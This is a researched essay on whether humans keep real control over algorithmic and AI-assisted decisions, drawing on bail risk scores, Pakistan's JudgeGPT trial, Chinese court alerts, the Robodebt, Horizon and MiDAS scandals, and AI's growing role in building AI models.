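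Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, complained that courts were rushing to adopt risk scores with virtually no evidence of how they affected jailing, crime or racial disparities. Kentucky, which she studied, became the standard example of a reform whose effects faded. According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of the score's initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016. Judges often disregarded the score, nobody oversaw how they used it, and they faced no penalty for ignoring it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the recommendations of Virginia's sentencing score, introduced in 2003, also had less effect over time. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the two states and concluded that a score's effects depend crucially on how judges use it.

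This is evidence that exposure alone does not gradually make judges obedient. But the Kentucky judges were free to ignore the score, and each time they did, they practised deciding without it. Judges who had to follow it, or had no time to do otherwise, would have had a different experience.

Kentucky also shows that the form of the advice matters. A program can tell a judge that a defendant is a moderate risk, or it can also recommend release without cash bail. Albright found a period between 2011 and 2013 when the predictions given to Kentucky judges stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The judges' decisions moved with the recommendations. A recommended action can therefore influence judges even when it tells them nothing new about the defendant, and newer court systems such as Abu Dhabi's recommend actions.

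Overriding the software keeps a human in control, but it doesn't make the result fair or accurate. A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a "moderate" score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges took the same label to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia gave Black defendants longer sentences than the score advised, while departures linked to age, employment or marital status tended to be lenient.

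The best attempt to find out whether overrides improve decisions is a 2025 article by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. It compares the decisions of 62 bail judges with the algorithmic recommendations they overrode. The judges who did better than the algorithm seemed to be using relevant facts that its score left out, and were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The sample is small, but the pattern is believable. Discretion helps when a judge has useful information that the algorithm lacks, and some judges are better than others at telling what is useful.

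A court manager could take this evidence as a reason to restrict overrides, particularly since simulations by Jon Kleinberg and others suggest that a well-built algorithm could outperform bail judges. If the court could identify the judges who override badly, it might require only them to follow the score. But in the Wisconsin trial the judge was more accurate than the score, so requiring judges to follow whatever score is available could make their decisions less accurate.

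### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Risk-scoring tools give judges a number or a one-line recommendation, but a language model can also write the reasoning, so judges have much more text they could adopt as their own. The largest trial of such a tool took place in Pakistan, where there are fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with about 30 in England and Wales.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report on JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with Pakistan's judiciary on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the program searches 129,235 rulings and statutes and passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model. The answer cites these extracts in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts at random to three groups:

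- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it, which covered invented citations and how to check for them.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT.

Training made far more difference than access. Compared with judges who had no access, those with the targeted course logged in about 56 more times and typed about 212 more prompts, while those with the general course logged in about 10 more times and typed about 25 more prompts. The researchers describe this as a fourfold increase in use, though these figures suggest it may have been larger.

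Even the trained judges used the program only occasionally. By week 40 they had typed a little over 200 prompts each. The average judge in the study decides 115 cases a month, or roughly 1,060 in 40 weeks, so a trained judge typed about one prompt for every five cases.

The headline result is that courts resolved more cases. Official records cover whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who took the targeted course in March 2024. At the median share, about 20% of judges, a district resolved some 1,848 more cases in a year, an increase of 6.3%. This comparison is weaker than the one between individual judges. Participation was voluntary, so districts with many early participants may have differed in other ways, although the researchers found only small differences in earlier years. The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges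 produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved about 30% more cases with the help of one prompt for every five cases, so something else may have contributed.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. To assess the writing, the researchers used a GPT model to compare each judge's opinions from before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for the control group. A GPT model may well favor prose that another GPT model has polished, but two Pakistani lawyers also compared a sample of the opinions without knowing which were which. Their choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

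None of this measures deference, but the researchers also read the chat logs, which show what judges asked for. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges wanted an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. Another fifth were what the paper calls "substantive AI delegation", where judges asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input of their own. Judges sent one prompt for every five cases, so they made about one such request for every 25 cases. Targeted training seemed to shift judges towards asking the model to carry out decisions they had already made.

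But the logs record only the requests and answers, so they don't show whether a judge who asked for a decision rejected it or copied it out. The trial did not plant wrong answers in the program to test whether judges would catch them, or compare the outcomes JudgeGPT proposed with the judges' rulings. Appeal rates can't show this either, because other judges in the same trial courts hear the appeals in these records. Some of them may have JudgeGPT too, so the judge hearing an appeal could accept the same error as the first judge. Reversals by the higher courts would be better evidence, but they take years to appear.

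Pakistan's Supreme Court listed automation bias among the risks of AI in an order that, as Nukta reports, told judges to "trust-but-verify". There is no figure for how often they verify.

### When the advice is wrong

The direct test of automation bias is to give people bad advice and count how many follow it. Two recent legal studies come close to doing this.

A court grants a default judgment when the defendant never responds to the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an audit of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted one. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, 10% called for a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. So officials can approve cases without careful review even when no AI is involved, and judges who use AI should be compared with unaided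 judges who have a realistic workload.

The Stanford team behind the audit then built an assistant that checks a file against the legal requirements and supports each recommendation with quotations from the documents. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it. The students had more time than court staff do. The average also combines the mistakes the assistant corrected with any it introduced, so it does not show how many students accepted a wrong recommendation.

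The other study, a survey and an audit from India, bears on whether users can tell when to doubt a chatbot's answer. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) put 60 contract problems to three chatbots and asked each for a verdict and a confidence score out of ten. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of nine or more in 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Many of the mistakes involved a statute that had changed in 2018, and the chatbots tended to apply the older rule. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge, which may have encouraged confidence. Still, a judge who checked only the answers that sounded unsure would have missed these high-confidence errors.

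In the survey, 380 Indian law students rated how often they verify citations. Students who had come across invented cases several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, and students who had come across none rated themselves 2.8. People may learn to check after coming across invented cases, or people who check may find more of them. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

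Outside law, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, told some that the mark came from a human and others that it came from AI, and let them correct it. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if they believed AI had given the original. When it was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Marking is a fair analogy for sentencing, since both attach a number to a judgment about quality or blame. If judges behaved the same way, they would let overly severe recommendations stand more often when these came from a machine than from a clerk, and defendants would receive harsher sentences as a result.

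### Warnings for Chinese judges who depart from the pattern

In all the American examples, a judge could ignore the machine without having to justify it to anyone. Chinese courts have been building a different kind of system, and The Diplomat (2019) described two early tools. One sent judges past judgments in similar cases, and the other, an "abnormal judgment warning", flagged rulings that differed significantly from those judgments.

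Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork that both have come to be used to supervise judges. Before ruling, judges must search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. If a draft departs from earlier rulings or from administrative guidelines, some platforms issue an alert and some propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. A provincial high court told Luo that the change was from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges in Jiangsu, where software can draft an entire opinion, called the result "multiple-choice justice".

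A duty to explain departures from a machine's advice can turn that advice into a rule without anyone declaring it binding. A judge who follows the software only has to sign, while one who departs from it has to write a memorandum, wait for a reply and risk annoying the people who decide on her promotion. This can happen even where the machine is officially just an adviser. In March 2026 China's top judge, Zhang Jun, insisted that AI keep an "assistive" role, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

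Caseloads make this worse. The South China Morning Post reports that judges in Shenzhen, whose court has its own language model, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. If such a judge disagreed with the software in about 30% of cases, as the Wisconsin judge did when the score was hidden, she would have 223 departures a year to justify. At an hour each, that would take 28 extra working days. She would probably depart from the software only in the cases she felt most strongly about, say 50, and follow it in the other 173. Her decisions would then match the software's in 93% of cases instead of 70%, even though she still disagreed with it in 30%.

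The 173 rulings also go into the database, where they make the next judge's departure look more abnormal. Nobody can tell from the record whether a ruling reflects the judge's opinion or a shortage of time.

Fear of blame also encourages officials to follow the machine, as Crootof expected it would where they are criticized only for departing from its advice. Fieldwork described in the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) found that the complexity of a sentencing system gave officials an excuse to pass on the blame when a sentence was wrong. It also found that prosecutors who saw the AI's recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts called for a different one.

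Judges in England and America have to explain why an earlier case does not apply, and this duty to give reasons makes them more careful. They give their reasons to the parties in a public judgment, and a higher court can review them. The Chinese judges Luo describes must instead explain themselves to their superiors, before there is a judgment. Internal court authorities often define what counts as a similar case, so a judge who defers to the software is partly deferring to them. To keep judges careful without pressing them to follow the machine, a court could require reasons for following it as well as for departing from it.

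Luo gives no figures for how often judges depart, or how often their superiors refuse permission. Chinese judges answered to court leaders long before the software arrived, and the fieldwork cannot show how much the alerts have added to their conformity. The alerts clearly make supervision much less work. A court president could never have read 744 draft judgments per judge, but now needs to look only at the ones the software flags.

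### What raises deference and what keeps it low

Whether judges keep deciding for themselves seems to depend most on how easily they can disagree with the machine. Kentucky's judges could ignore the score freely, and its influence faded. Chinese judges have to ask permission to depart from the recommended outcome, and on Luo's account they increasingly start from it and look for precedents to support it. The comparison is rough because the two legal systems are so different, and there may be other explanations. But the mechanism is simple and doesn't depend on national character, so an American court that began to question judges about their overrides should expect fewer of them.

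The effort of checking the machine's work matters nearly as much, and the older evidence is probably too reassuring about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that research so far does not suggest over-reliance, but they reviewed risk scores and left out software that drafts documents. A bail judge can compare a score with a short file she would have read anyway. To check a draft judgment properly, a judge has to read everything the machine read, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. If judges did this, the savings that the UAE's Ministry of Justice expects from its system would mostly disappear. Quotations that link to the source, as in the Stanford assistant and JudgeGPT, make it easier to check what the draft includes but are less help in finding what it leaves out.

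Judges are better able to resist a machine's recommendation when they have relevant information that the machine lacks, as the more accurate judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang apparently did. A judge who has heard a witness has such information, but one who decides on paper from the machine's own summary has almost none. Letting judges reach a provisional view before they see the recommendation should also help, though the court would then save less time.

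In Pakistan, training made judges use the program much more, but it also seemed to make them use it for safer tasks, so it could have either increased or reduced their deference overall. A lack of systematic training is hardly better. *China*, an entry in the Blavatnik School of Government's atlas of AI in criminal justice, describes training in that country as neither compulsory nor systematic.

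More accurate software may make judges less vigilant. If people learn to check by encountering mistakes, as the Indian survey hints, better software will give them less practice. A judge with 744 cases a year and a program that is wrong once in ten will encounter about 74 errors a year, and will soon learn to read its drafts with suspicion. If the program is wrong once in a thousand cases, she will go more than a year between errors on average. She may be right to trust it in almost every case, but she will be badly out of practice at checking when it does make a mistake.

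## Whether errors in automated decisions are found and corrected

If a judge overlooks a mistake in a machine's draft, others may still catch it. The losing side may appeal, a journalist may collect similar complaints, or an auditor may notice odd totals. The hope that errors will keep humans in charge depends on these later corrections. Three public systems allow a test. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS issued faulty official decisions, and Britain's Horizon supplied evidence that human courts used to convict people. None of them was a court, but human judges or tribunals could hear challenges to all three, so people had the authority to overrule the software from the start.

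### Robodebt and the debts that never existed

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records gave income for the year. Robodebt divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

Take a casual worker who earned A$26,000 in a year. She worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claimed nothing, then had no work for 13 fortnights and claimed benefit. Suppose, to keep the rates simple, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so A$500 was the right amount each time and she owes nothing. The software assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. On that income her benefit would have been

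500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50,

so it finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. Robodebt also applied a 10% penalty, which brings her bill to A$6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. If they stop claiming whenever they have a job, as this worker did, the error always makes them look overpaid, because averaging can only add income to the fortnights when they had none. The software did the division correctly but had been designed to do the wrong calculation, so checking the arithmetic would never have found the error.

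Recipients then had to disprove the debt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, records that the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so a person billed in 2016 might need payslips from six years earlier. The government had the power to ask employers and banks for the real figures but did not use it. Between 2015 and 2019 it claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, and collected A$751 million.

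According to the summary of its report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it until November 2019. The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews official decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous rulings, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme also continued despite inquiries by several oversight agencies.

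The department could carry on because a first-tier ruling settled only one person's debt. It could cancel that debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal against its losses, so no higher court had the chance to make a ruling that bound it in other cases. This approach also made financial sense. If one recipient in a hundred had appealed and all of them had won, the department would have lost about 1% of what it was claiming.

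Deanna Amato brought the challenge that ended the practice, after the government took her tax refund to pay a supposed debt. When her case reached the Federal Court in 2019, the government conceded that averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, followed in August 2022. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes its finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A sealed chapter recommended referring several people for prosecution. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method got into a government scheme, and that she was startled by the many other ways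 the scheme had failed the public.

Compensation is still being paid. A first settlement paid victims about A$112 million in 2022, and their lawyers appealed against it in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides another A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, so the average is about A$3,800 each. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

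### Horizon and the courts that believed it

Faults in Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, made it look as if money was missing from local branches, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who managed those branches responsible. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people faced prosecution, that only 50 to 60 were not convicted, and that some 236 went to prison. Other counts of the convicted range from more than 700 to more than 900, partly because the Post Office did not bring all the prosecutions.

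Human courts reached all of these verdicts, and a rule of evidence helps to explain them. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office objected that prosecutions might fail on this technical ground alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

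A subpostmaster could rarely rebut the presumption because, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, the evidence needed is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. She could see the figures on her screen, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of faults. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in July 2025 that a number of employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

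Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, compares more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 with only 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. Either subpostmasters had become far more dishonest when they received new software, or the software was wrong. A magistrate could not see this pattern in a single trial about money missing from one branch, and only prosecutors were in a position to count the cases.

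Correction came from outside the criminal courts. In May 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters. A group of more than 500 took the Post Office to the High Court in 2017, and the judge ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls. The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, but most of the others still stood in January 2024, when a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, drew more than ten million viewers in the first week of the month. The drama prompted Parliament to quash the remaining Horizon convictions in bulk with an Act that became law on 24 May.

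The Post Office's spending on its defence explains part of the delay. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that it spent more than £100 million of public money, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

Much of the response to the Post Office Horizon scandal remains unfinished. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Late in the year, the inquiry had still not published its final report. The police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, but did not expect to have their files ready for prosecutors before late 2027, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects'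 in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. A separate group of about 100 subpostmasters, whom the benefits ministry prosecuted with the Post Office's support, is still waiting for reviews, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes the process as slow.

### The presumption survives

The presumption that made the convictions easy is still in force. Lawyers had warned Parliament about computer evidence by January 2011, in a submission on banking fraud, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). By 2020 experts had written recommendations at the Ministry of Justice's request. The ministry asked for evidence again in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and admitted disputed computer evidence only if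 the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after the minister indicated plans to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead. The next amendments to those rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October, and none of the listed changes concerns computer evidence.

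The Ministry of Justice argues that the miscarriages happened because people deliberately failed to examine and disclose the evidence, and that requiring extra proof of reliability could slow down trials, according to BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. The ministry is right that a new rule cannot stop a prosecutor from hiding documents, but the presumption that computers are reliable makes hiding them more effective. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, keeping quiet about its faults would not have been enough to win. Delay also seems less of a worry given the practice of other countries. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot read from a minister's letter, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests. He added that criminal justice still functions in those countries.

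The presumption fits language models even less well than it fitted Horizon, an accounting program. An expert with access to Horizon's code and logs could trace a false shortfall to a particular bug, but nobody can yet reliably trace a sentence in a draft judgment to its cause in the language model that wrote it. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, raised the problem of opaque systems with the ministry.

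### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and their employers had reported. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer had any reason to open. Claimants who did not reply within ten days could receive a finding of fraud that no official had read. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, and the agency could take it from their wages and tax refunds. In many cases, MiDAS had spread a claimant's wages evenly across three months, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period.

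The agency later reviewed 22,427 of MiDAS's automatic fraud findings and concluded that about 93% of them involved no fraud. This figure covers only the people MiDAS accused, so it is not the error rate for all claims. The system was slow to lose its authority because claimants had nowhere else to take their disputes, and the automatic findings continued for nearly two years.

Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings without human review that August. Getting damages took far longer. The state argued that claimants had missed a deadline, and later that they could not sue it for money at all. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in July 2022. The state then settled for $20 million.

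### From warning to correction

| | Robodebt | Horizon | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions began | 2015 | 1999 | October 2013 |
| Public warning | End of 2016 | May 2009 | April 2015 |
| Wrong decisions stopped | November 2019 | 2015 | August 2015 |
| Most past decisions undone | 2020 | May 2024 | 2017 |
| Warning to undoing | 3 to 4 years | 15 years | About 2 years |
| Who forced it | Litigants in the Federal Court | Litigants, journalists, a television drama, Parliament | Litigants in a federal court |

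These dates make the authorities look faster than they were, because insiders often knew of the errors before the public did. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's Prime Minister accuses the previous government of ignoring victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years. The Prime Minister is a political opponent of that government, but the Royal Commission's chronology broadly supports the accusation.

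Horizon's errors took the longest to correct, probably in part because they led to criminal convictions. A government can cancel a debt by changing its records, but a conviction normally stands until an appeal court overturns it. Each subpostmaster had to come forward, find a lawyer and show that Horizon had mattered in their own case. Some had pleaded guilty to avoid prison, which made an appeal even harder.

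In all three cases, some people recognised the error early but had no power to correct the system, and those who had that power did not want to use it. An Australian tribunal member knew that averaging was wrong and had full authority over the debt in front of her, but none beyond it. Correcting one case at a time works reasonably well for the scattered mistakes of human judges, but a software fault that affects hundreds of thousands of people needs someone who can order a change to the software. To keep control, humans therefore need more than the ability to spot an error and overrule the machine in a single case.

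The owners of the software also had strong reasons not to change it. Australia's government expected savings, and the Post Office, which spent £100 million denying its software's faults, had a prosecution record to defend. The faults in Colorado's benefits system also lasted for many years, although nobody there spent such a sum denying them.

### If the court had been automated too

Suppose 10,000 people had appealed against income averaging. If seven in ten human tribunal members could see the flaw, about 7,000 appeals would succeed and 3,000 would fail. A lawyer who compared the rulings would realise that the tribunal was treating the same method as lawful in some cases and unlawful in others, and would have a good reason to ask a higher court to settle the question.

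If one program decided all 10,000 appeals with the same 70% chance of detecting the flaw, the expected number of successful appeals would still be 7,000, but either all 10,000 people would win or none would. If they all won, the result would be better than anything human tribunals could offer, since the department would lose every case from the first day and would probably have to stop averaging within a month. But there is a 30% chance that they would all lose, and then the rulings would agree and nothing in them would suggest a mistake.

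A good language model might well do better than 70%. The flaw in averaging is easy to see, and a current model given the casual worker's payslips would probably detect that she earned nothing while she was claiming. It would also have no career that could benefit from siding with the department. An error is more likely to go uncorrected if the same government builds both the department's system and the court's. Its engineers might give the court's software the department's formula, or connect it to the department's record of her income, and her appeal would then repeat the calculation that produced the debt.

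The Horizon cases show that a legal rule can lead independent people to make the same error, much as a program would. About 95% of defendants lost, before many different judges, magistrates and juries, who worked separately but applied the same presumption to evidence from the same source. The acquittals of the other 5% did not expose the error either, perhaps because an acquittal in one town gave no reason and was of little use to a defendant in another.

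The cases that finally exposed the faults also depended on the court's power over the software's owner. In the High Court, the subpostmasters could demand Fujitsu's records of known errors and question its engineers. If the court ran on software, the records in dispute might be its own. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes reports that the courts service in England covered up a fault in its IT system that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to seem lost. Human judges could at least hear a complaint about that system without being part of it. An automated court would have to order disclosure against itself, and under present law it would start by presuming that it was working properly.

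Parliament could still have stepped in, as it did in 2024. But by then the High Court had established, after months of argument between experts, that Horizon was at fault, and journalists, the makers of the drama and ministers could all rely on its ruling. Without that ruling, Parliament would have had to weigh the word of several hundred people convicted of dishonesty against the Post Office's word and Horizon's records.

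### Corrections that software makes easier

Someone who trusts errors to keep humans in charge can fairly reply that people prevailed in every one of these cases. Robodebt ended, Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions, and MiDAS no longer accuses people by itself. Every delay came from people who defended the software for human reasons, not from the software itself, and once they gave up, the correction was quick. With one announcement, Australia's government stopped relying on averaging alone everywhere. It could not have corrected several thousand officials that way if each had a different bad habit.

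Human courts are also slow to admit mistakes that involve no software. In the debate on computer evidence recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti mentioned a law student who spent three years in prison because of mistaken identity. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. Prosecutors knew by 2009 that another man's DNA was on the victim's clothing, but the Court of Appeal did not clear Malkinson until 2023. The delay between the evidence and the correction was about as long as in the Horizon cases.

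This reply is a strong answer to anyone who thinks human courts correct their own errors well. It is weaker as evidence about automated systems in general, because the table can compare discovery times only for faults that somebody found. The true average must therefore be longer than the table suggests.

Capture, a floppy-disk program that some post offices used before Horizon, suggests what such a list leaves out. It too could produce false shortfalls. When Lord Beamish first raised it, the Post Office said it had no information about the system. Campaigners pieced the details together from former users, and people listened mainly because Horizon was already famous. The first Capture appeal reached the Court of Appeal about 25 years after Horizon replaced the program. The woman whose conviction is in question has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for a result.

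The Post Office opposes the appeals. Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* reports the argument of its chairman, Nigel Railton, that it isn't clear how far the prosecutions relied on Capture and that other evidence may support the convictions. That could be true of a particular case. But the government's advisory board on compensation found the argument neither balanced nor persuasive, and the commission that investigates possible miscarriages of justice thinks there is a clear case that the convictions are unsafe. In October 2026 ministers confirmed an independent investigation into all the software that came before Horizon.

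Lord Beamish believes that there are fewer than 30 Capture convictions. Horizon had more than 900, enough to produce a sixfold jump in the figures, a group action by 500 people and a television series. Thirty people scattered across the country cannot easily find each other, and no law firm will risk millions on their behalf. Better software would therefore make the remaining faults rarer but harder to correct. If an automated court decides a million cases a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it wrongs 100 people a year, perhaps through a dozen unrelated faults. Each fault then has eight or nine victims a year, and each victim has to persuade somebody that a court that is right 99.99% of the time was wrong in his case.

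## Whether humans are still the builders

The reply about human error depends on humans designing the systems. Humans clearly designed Robodebt. Somebody decided to divide a year's income by 26, and an engineer could have found that instruction in the software and deleted it. A language model that drafts judgments contains no such instruction, and AI systems now help make these models.

### A rule that nobody wrote

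The housing law from the earlier example lets tenants stay another six months if leaving would cause "serious hardship". A programmer who automates it by hand has to write a rule, such as "grant the extension if the tenant is seriously ill". A team that trains a model instead of writing a rule chooses past cases for the model to learn from, an objective (usually to match the outcomes of those cases as closely as possible) and the tests the finished model must pass. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's output fits the past cases.

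A tiny model shows what can come out of this. Suppose it receives only two facts, whether the tenant is ill and whether she has a lawyer, and that half of the ill tenants and half of the healthy ones had a lawyer. In the past, judges found hardship at these rates:

| | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 75% | 45% |
| Not ill | 40% | 10% |

A starting value of 10%, plus 35 points for illness and 30 for a lawyer, fits the table exactly. If the software grants the extension whenever the total exceeds 50%, ill tenants always get it if they have a lawyer and never if they don't. The judges granted it to 45% of ill tenants without lawyers. The software would therefore require ill tenants to have a lawyer to stay longer in their homes, a rule that no legislator, judge or programmer chose.

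An engineer who noticed this could set the lawyer's number to zero, but that would make things worse, because illness would then give a total of 45% and every ill tenant would lose. She would have to take the lawyer out of the data and retrain the model. It would then learn the averages, 60% for ill tenants and 25% for the rest, and every ill tenant would win.

Even this repair works only because the model has three numbers with obvious meanings. A large language model has billions of unlabeled numbers and processes the whole file. It could detect a lawyer's involvement from the style of the letters, so the engineer would have no single fact to remove.

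An error in a trained model may therefore have no author and no line of code to correct. People still contributed to it, since judges decided the old cases and somebody selected them. Arthur Samuel could trace the result back to those choices, as he did with his checkers program. But none of those people chose the rule that the tenant would complain about, and some errors would appear even with perfect training data, as the birthday example showed.

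### Who does the building now

AI companies are also giving AI more of the work of making models. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, one of the three companies whose models Learned Hand uses to draft rulings in Los Angeles. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic sells the product they describe.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude, the company's language model, had written more than 80% of its merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

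In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as with no AI. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing. Anthropic also expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff estimated.

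The code used to build a model can change what the model learns, even though that code does not decide cases. Suppose an AI system writes the script that prepares old judgments for training, and the script discards every file longer than 100 pages. The training data would then lack many of the hardest cases, and the model would learn the law mostly from easy ones. The people in charge, who chose to train on all the judgments, may not know that any were left out.

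In September, Anthropic published a broader measure that covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) The company based the share on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders cannot normally read. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', so they may eventually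 be able to check the figure.

Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. People still choose which problems to work on, and one of the company's tests suggests that they are still needed for this. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Because the judge was a model, its ratings may not match an expert's.

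### Whether machine builders would make fewer mistakes

Having machines do the building might solve the problem of human mistakes. Anthropic's engineers ran an automated reviewer on past changes to their code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website and missed the rest. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through.

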